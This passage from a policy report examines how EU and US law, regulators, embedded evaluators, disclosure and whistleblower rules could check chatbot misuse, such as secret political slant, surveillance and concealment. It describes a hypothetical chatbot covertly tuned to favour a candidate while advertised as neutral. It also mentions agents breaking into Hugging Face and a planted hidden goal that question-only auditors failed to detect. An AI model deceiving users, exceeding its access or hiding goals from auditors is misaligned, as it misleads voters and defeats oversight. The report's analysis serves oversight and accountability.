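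| US consumer protection law | Companies | A misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Federal agencies |

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans a list of practices, including AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban on these systems into four conditions. Someone must have put the system on the market or used it. The system must use one of those techniques. The technique must be meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

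The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that enforcers of the Act's ban on manipulative AI do not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate people. True statements can also break the ban, because the Commission borrows from consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way. A chatbot that gave only the facts in favour of a dam might therefore break the ban, although ordinary persuasion remains legal.

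The harm condition is the main obstacle in political cases. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treats broader damage to society as a possible addition. A chatbot that sold fraudulent products could meet the condition, but a voter who picked a different candidate because of a chatbot has no injury or loss to show. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concludes that significant harm is legally very difficult to prove in an election. The organisation also complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines lack concrete examples about elections.

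A broader reading is possible. The guidelines tell enforcers to consider indirect and systemic effects and the number of people affected, and one of the Act's aims is to protect democracy. But they also say authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because the fines are the highest in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is right.

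Article 5 of the EU AI Act does less to limit surveillance with chatbots. It bans some kinds of social scoring, and it bans predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their personality or profile. A police unit that used a chatbot to summarise activists' posts might do neither, though data protection law would still apply to it.

### A duty to disclose the machine

Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule does not require deployers to reveal the instructions they give the chatbot.

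Deployers must also disclose that AI wrote a published text on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A propaganda outlet with a real editor could rely on this exception.

Other parts of the Act will apply later than planned. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the EU adopted them in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. The start date of the rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence elections, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities is August 2030.

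### Exemptions for national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption also covers the practices the Act prohibits (DLA Piper, 2025). An intelligence service or its contractor could therefore use a manipulative chatbot that the Act would forbid a shop to use.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if the police use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. The Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case on phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by mentioning national security. But a court can test that claim only if somebody brings a case, and the targets of a secret system seldom know about it.

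The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has an AI convention that mainly binds governments and companies acting on their behalf. Each state can choose how to deal with other companies. The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention in September 2024. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* discusses the convention's protection of the "integrity of democratic processes" and of people's fair access to public debate. These terms describe a slanted chatbot in an election much better than "significant harm" does.

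The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence. It also lets states exempt activities that protect national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions. Nobody can fine a state for breaking it. The convention needed five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

### American consumer protection

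The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but not against the Pentagon or the FBI. To prove deception, it must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, but it does not have to prove intent.

The FTC began using its powers against the leading developers in 2026. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported the investigation in September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The FTC issued subpoenas in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios was first to report them, in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety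 incidents* (2026). A person familiar with the inquiry told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also planned to question executives, and later that month it demanded testimony from some at Anthropic.

The inquiry is about safety incidents, and the reports do not mention slanted answers or political surveillance, but the FTC could investigate those in the same way. It can compare a company's marketing with its internal records to find out whether the company did what it told customers it would. For example, it could check OpenAI's promise that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which outsiders cannot do.

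The penalties available to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are weaker than those in Europe. For a first offence, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop, with fines if the company later breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of going straight to a federal court to win refunds for consumers.

State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer laws, many of which allow fines for a first offence. Most attorneys general are elected by voters, so they can act when the president's appointees will not.

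### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (discussion draft) |
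| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Limits on the government's own use | None described | None described | None described |

Hashim and colleagues describe FRONTIER and MONITOR as placing all duties on developers. Under FRONTIER, an independent organisation might find a hidden loyalty in a model, but the bill would not stop an agency from using a model without one to profile protesters. MONITOR's licence covers whether a company may release a model, not how an agency uses it afterwards.

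Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for *unintended* actions that their models take against other people. This liability might not cover a chatbot that a developer has deliberately slanted, or an agency's use of a model to search purchased location data, because in both cases the model does what was intended. SAFE mainly addresses the danger of companies losing control of their models, rather than misuse by the powerful people who control them. Its government evaluators could still find a secret loyalty in a model if they tested for one. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

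Other laws limit the American government's own use of conversational AI. The Constitution, for instance, restricts searches and retaliation, and Congress forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, applies this ban to material that hides an agency's authorship. The office can report violations but cannot punish anyone.

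### A chatbot secretly tuned for a candidate

Suppose a developer retrains its popular chatbot to favour one candidate two months before an election. The chatbot emphasises that candidate's strengths and the rival's failures, and nearly all its statements are true. The developer, which has a worldwide turnover of €36.5 billion, advertises the chatbot as neutral.

In the EU, the obvious rule to apply is the ban on manipulation. The developer put the chatbot on the market, and giving selective answers while falsely claiming neutrality could count as a deceptive technique. Investigators could cite experiments such as Lin and colleagues' to argue that these answers would change some people's votes. But the case would probably fail to show significant harm, unless the Court of Justice accepted damage to the election itself as such harm.

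From December 2027, enforcers could also argue that the chatbot was a high-risk system because its developer intended it to influence votes. High-risk systems are legal, but developers must assess their risks and document how the systems work. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system falls into this category only if it is "directed towards electoral influence, not merely … incidentally capable of it". The draft guidelines exclude a general-purpose chatbot if it has sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice.

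Here the developer did intend to influence the election but told everyone that the chatbot was a general assistant. The Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by the developer's own documents. A dishonest developer could therefore argue that its chatbot was not high-risk, even though the draft guidelines look at underlying objectives.

The Digital Services Act fits this case better if the chatbot is large enough. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). It was the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to elections. The Commission would have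 to show that the company had failed to assess or deal with the danger, but would not have to find a voter who was harmed. The failure should be easy to show if the company created the danger itself. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

Under any of these rules, investigators would need training data, internal messages or engineers' testimony to show that someone had ordered the slant. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, can now get such evidence. The July amendment made it the only supervisor of most chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model. It can order a company to explain its system and preserve documents, and it can enter offices, copy files and question staff.

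Officials need the company's consent to use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa. This could slow the investigation, because an official who found the incriminating instruction while checking a risk assessment might have to obtain it again under the other law.

If the AI Office proved a breach of Article 5, it could order the company to fix or withdraw the chatbot and fine it up to about €2.6 billion (7% of €36.5 billion). If the company ignored an order, the office could fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or €5 million, per day. But the office must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. When a national authority asks the office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, and the election would be over by then.

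In the United States, the FTC would base its case on the company's claim that the chatbot was neutral. It would have to use the marketing material and training records together to show that the claim was false and mattered to customers. The company would reply that the First Amendment protects political opinions and that newspapers also endorse candidates. That is a good defence of the chatbot's opinions but a much weaker one of a false advertisement. If the company had never claimed to be neutral, the FTC would have to argue that the company's silence misled people, which is harder.

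An attorney general could bring a similar case under state law. If the candidate's campaign had arranged the tuning, it could also count as an illegal corporate contribution under election law. The likely remedy under consumer law is an order to stop the deception or disclose the slant, possibly with fines in a state case.

Neither the AI Act nor American consumer law provides for a new election. A national court may be able to order one under the country's constitution. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, citing evidence of a manipulative online campaign. Judges could hardly annul an election over a chatbot's slant discovered a year after the vote.

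### When the regulator is the danger

Regulators can misuse their power or serve the companies they supervise. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they know far more about the models than officials do, so an agency that cannot run its own tests has to rely on the developer's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed American testing requirement would be only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency responsible for it.

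Governments can also use regulators to punish critics. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey relied on consumer protection law, which could also be used to expose a chatbot secretly tuned to favor a candidate. A company that receives such a demand may decide it is easier to flatter the president than to respond.

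The FTC's inquiry raises a similar worry, because it covers Anthropic, and a court had found that the same administration retaliated against the company. The evidence does not suggest that the inquiry is also retaliation, since it covers OpenAI too, which had accepted a Pentagon deal, and the safety incidents gave the FTC an ordinary reason to ask questions. But a regulator whose members depend on the president will find it hard to convince people that it is not retaliating.

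Limits on appointment and dismissal are meant to reduce this dependence. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to one party, and a president may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 anyway. These limits protect a regulator only if courts enforce them. The Federal Election Commission goes further. It has six members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to act. This prevents one party from using it against the other, but it also means the commission often deadlocks.

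The regulator proposed in the three federal bills would lack even the FTC's formal protection, because it would sit in a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. A Commerce Secretary who could block a release on safety grounds might delay a model whose answers annoyed the president. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by private assessors. They would be more independent of the companies, but not of the White House. The EU's AI Office has a similar weakness because it is part of the Commission, a political body.

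Judicial review can correct some abuses. If national law requires it, the AI Office must get a judge's authorisation before an on-site inspection, and the judge checks that the planned measures are not arbitrary or excessive. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines. In the United States, Anthropic won its first injunction 17 days after it sued, though another court later deferred to the Pentagon on a related order. Judges usually defer most to governments on national security, the area outsiders know least about. Companies can afford to sue, but users of a slanted chatbot may not know they have a reason to.

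Dividing power between several regulators also helps, because if the FTC ignored a slanted chatbot whose owner supported the president, a state attorney general could still sue. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan in July 2026, would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most advanced models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The drawback of having many enforcers is that any of the 50 state attorneys general can do what Bailey did.

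The EU has given its AI Office sole charge of most leading chatbots. One expert office may do better work than 27 small ones, but if it declines to act, a national authority cannot take over the case under the AI Act. The authority can send the office a reasoned request, which it must answer, and anyone may complain, but the office still decides whether to act.

The wording of the rule matters as much as who enforces it. A ban on "biased" answers lets officials decide what counts as neutral, a weakness critics also saw in Trump's order on "woke" AI. A rule against hidden instructions applies only if the company told the chatbot to favour someone and concealed it. A partisan official could still enforce that rule selectively, but would need to produce an instruction, a training file or a witness, and the company could comply by disclosing the slant.

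Such a rule would do little about a government that secretly uses a chatbot under a national security exemption. Someone outside the security service needs permission to read its files. In Britain, this is the job of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects the intelligence agencies. Judges who work with the commissioner must approve the agencies' most intrusive warrants. The commissioner publishes an annual report, but the prime minister can remove passages from it first.

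## Independent inspection, disclosure and whistleblowing

A rule against hidden instructions does little if nobody outside the company finds out about them. Outsiders can learn of them from an inspector with access to the company's systems, from something the company publishes, or from an employee who reports them. But companies largely decide what inspectors may read and what to publish, and they can dismiss employees who report hidden instructions.

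### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun working with this kind of access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have equipment and workspace in the company's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto them. However, Anthropic can require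 redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

Anthropic says it uses this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information could help attackers or competitors. Evaluators read the material and publish their conclusions. The public then relies on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which helps more if METR can also show its evidence.

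Outside evaluators can sometimes publish very little of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment it could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one EconoTimes describes. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

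A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report, including evidence that METR, a private nonprofit, had already read. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence, but that the company could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

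*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR discloses ties of a kind that might require an accountant to give up an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

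METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. Donations fund it, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Companies can refuse evaluators access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but "no" goes too far. If Anthropic sent the evaluators home or cut the core of a report, the public would probably hear about it, and the company would have to explain itself.

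### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Six people for four months |
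| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One selected run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce likewise states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

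Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, will receive the full findings. The committee is not independent of the company in the way a regulator or a court would be.

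Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This restriction could matter a great deal in a case of deliberate misuse. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that an executive ordered staff to slant the model's answers. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document recorded the order, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions. However, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

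### What the evaluators are not looking for

These programmes grew out of fears that companies will lose control of their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside companies, mainly because tests of a finished model come too late. Such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

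That focus excludes much of the misuse a powerful developer could commit. OpenAI describes Apollo's task as finding out whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". A model that secretly favours a candidate because the chief executive wanted it to is carrying out its developer's intentions, so it could pass the examination. The examination would cover a secret loyalty planted by a foreign agent or a rogue engineer if that loyalty led the model to undermine its safeguards.

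Transluce's review of tests for manipulation comes closest to covering political slant. If OpenAI has no test for favouring a party, Transluce could point that out. None of the four assignments covers contracts with police forces or ministries. Amodei promised that evaluators would verify Anthropic's "commitments", which could include its ban on mass surveillance of Americans. But an evaluator in Anthropic's office can see no more of the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov than Anthropic can.

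Giving evaluators wider assignments would fix part of this. An embedded evaluator could compare the system prompts in use with the published ones, read the company's instructions to the people who rate answers, and check which customers have exceptions to the usage policy. The evaluator would need permission to look at different files, but not a new kind of access.

Evaluators would also need agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies because nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards together. Political slant is also hard to measure, but whether someone has planted an instruction is a yes-or-no question.

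### Who audits the executive

The US government has its own testers, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that these bodies have a conflict of interest because they work for the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or obeys a foreign state, but no reason to check whether it favours the president or another senior official in that branch.

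Officials already rely heavily on these models. In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and whole departments have since given models to their staff. Congressional offices mostly use the ordinary commercial products to research topics and draft memos. So a small preference in a few models could affect work in every branch of government.

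The executive also has leverage over the companies that could plant such a preference, because it awards contracts, grants export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. A company might even bias its model without being asked, if it expects a friendlier model to win approval faster. Because the government's evaluations are classified, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tested for this bias.

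Dillingham and colleagues cite as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts. An appeals court called it unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was legal. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of what the executive branch can do to a supplier, though it also shows that a supplier can refuse in public. Neither case involved a secret loyalty, and the argument is about incentives, not anything an administration is known to have done.

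Elections weaken the conflict of interest somewhat, because a new president has a strong motive to check models for loyalty to the previous president. Anyone planting such a loyalty would have to take that into account. But the check might come four or eight years later, when the model would be long out of use and the damage done.

Dillingham and colleagues propose a technical team that answers to Congress, either in an existing agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models that the government uses and would publish its results where possible. But that office closed because a new majority in Congress cut off its funding, and a majority from the president's party could do the same to a team that embarrassed the president. Members of Congress might also like a model that favours them,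 which the executive's testers would have good reason to look for. Two sets of testers with opposed interests would therefore cover more than either alone.

Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models, which many officials also use. A company could then tell an official who wanted a secret loyalty built into a model that outsiders would find it. That warning is less convincing given an experiment they cite, in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only auditors with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Testing commercial products would also miss models that developers tailor to classified work, like Claude Gov.

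Courts can force parties to disclose evidence that no tester would see, but only after someone sues. The emails and memoranda in Anthropic's case showed that the Pentagon had changed its reasons for calling the company a risk.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, can open inquiries on their own initiative. They can read classified files and the logs on an agency's own systems, so they are better placed than anyone at Anthropic to discover whether analysts are using Claude on Americans' messages. But they are vulnerable to the executive branch they oversee. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Secretary of Defense can also stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect national security, but must then give Congress an explanation.

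### What publication reveals

Publication costs less than inspection and lets anyone check. Its value depends on who chose the contents.

| Document | What it reveals | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, and changes to them | Deployers' prompts; anything trained into the model |
| Behaviour specification | How the developer intends its model to act | Whether the model does so; exceptions for particular customers |
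| Report on government data demands | How many requests came in and how many the company granted | What the police wanted to know; data that governments buy or collect themselves |
| Misuse report | Methods, targets and some suspected sponsors | Approved customers, and users whom nobody caught |
| Register of government AI | Which tools public bodies use | What officials ask them; secret work |

Publishing system prompts has let researchers follow xAI's edits to Grok almost day by day, but it doesn't prove that the published text is the one in use. An embedded evaluator could check this, which might be the cheapest useful addition to the current programmes. OpenAI has also promised in its published specification not to slant ChatGPT, so an employee or regulator who finds a slant can show that the company broke its promise.

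Companies' reports on data demands show whether requests are growing. American law lets companies report secret national security orders only in broad ranges, so readers may not be able to tell a handful from several hundred. Totals can also obscure the most important cases, because a request for one kidnapper's chats and a reverse search for everyone who asked about a protest might each count as one request. Companies could report reverse searches separately with little extra work. Abdalla says the Global Network Initiative is preparing a study of how governments and others use legal process to obtain data from AI services.

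Companies publish nearly all of this voluntarily and can stop. The disclosures required by law mostly concern other dangers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not how they handle politics. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of the content used in training, including the main websites. This could reveal that a developer relied heavily on state media's own sites, but it would probably miss copies of state media articles on other sites.

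Governments publish less about their own use. Britain requires its ministries to register algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly, with exemptions for security. AlgorithmWatch easily found which tools Britain, Germany and Switzerland had developed or bought, but the registers gave only limited information about how the tools affect decisions. Switzerland's GovGPT, a chatbot for officials, appeared repeatedly in the Swiss press but not on government websites. When German opposition MPs asked about AI in the federal government in 2025, the government mostly referred them to material it had already published.

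Britain's justice ministry has a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. A public register can record the deal, but not whether an official asked ChatGPT to summarise the case against a policy or only the case for it. Publishing every prompt would expose private and confidential matters, and officials would probably switch to using chatbots on their own phones. The register could still list the supplier, the standing instructions given to the model, and any changes the department requested to what the model refuses to do.

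### What protects insiders who speak

Only insiders can recognise some misuse from the traces it leaves. A training file full of flattering answers about one politician might be part of an experiment or a plan to promote that politician, and the engineer who received the order knows which. Companies have tried to keep such people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the condition after journalists reported it.

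California's SB 53 has protected some insiders since January 2026. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish an employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

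A chatbot that secretly favours a candidate would not meet this definition. SB 53 also covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An advertising engineer who found the slant would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected law-breaking to the authorities. She would have to point to a law that the slant had broken, such as the one against false advertising. Neither statute would protect her if she went to a newspaper.

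The EU's whistleblower directive is much broader. It protects contractors, subcontractors' staff, trainees and former employees as well as current ones. It already covered breaches of data protection and consumer law, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. A company that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. A whistleblower may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, usually three months, or immediately if the public interest is in imminent danger. If an employee went straight to the press about a slanted chatbot two months before an election, their protection could depend on whether a judge agreed that the chatbot was such a danger.

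Federal protection for AI whistleblowers in the US is still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law, or a failure to deal with a serious danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover independent contractors, and companies could not make workers sign the protection away. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

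SB 53's omission of contractors is a large gap, because contractors often do the work in which misuse would be visible. They rate answers during post-training, so they could be told to reward a political slant. They also review users' conversations. Both jobs could show them things that many permanent employees never see. If they report misuse, an agency can stop offering them shifts without formally dismissing them.

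Whistleblower protection also has gaps for classified work. American law protects a defence contractor's employee who reports law-breaking to Congress or an inspector general. Separate, narrower rules cover the intelligence agencies. The law gives no such protection to someone who hands classified files to a journalist. The EU directive leaves classified information to national law. Even reporting through a protected channel may achieve little if the conduct is legal, as profiling people from purchased location data may be.

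### Which checks people have tried

In the table, "tested" means someone has used the check on a real case of that kind, whether or not it worked. "Partly tested" means the check exists, but it has been tried only in experiments or on related problems, or its results are incomplete. "Only proposed" means nobody has yet put it into practice for that purpose. A dash means the check is a poor fit.

| Check | Surveillance | Manipulation | Concealment |
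|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Tested: agents needed one to unmask a ChatGPT user | – | – |
| Keeping fewer records | Partly tested: worked for Google's location histories | – | – |
| Suppliers' refusals and bans | Tested: slowed some users, but Mali's system kept running | Tested: ChatGPT refused to plan a smear that went ahead anyway | – |
| Laws against deception | Partly tested: the FTC has demanded privacy policies | Partly tested: the EU's ban requires proof of significant harm | Partly tested: open to partisan use, as in Missouri |
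| Questioning models from outside | – | Partly tested: finds a slant, but not who ordered it | Tested: exposed censored answers in Chinese models |
| Embedded evaluators | Only proposed: current assignments leave out customers | Partly tested: Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests | Partly tested: auditors with training data found a planted goal |
| Testers who answer to Congress | – | Only proposed | Only proposed |
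| Published system prompts | – | Tested: revealed xAI's edits to Grok | Partly tested: miss whatever training has hidden |
| Reports on data demands | Partly tested: give totals, not purposes | – | – |
| Companies' misuse reports | Tested: exposed operations in Mali, Iran and China | Tested: exposed the UAE-linked network | – |
| Registers of government AI | Partly tested: omit security work | – | Partly tested: name tools, not prompts |
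| Whistleblower protection | Partly tested: weakest for classified work | Partly tested in the EU; only proposed in US federal law | Partly tested in the EU; only proposed in US federal law |
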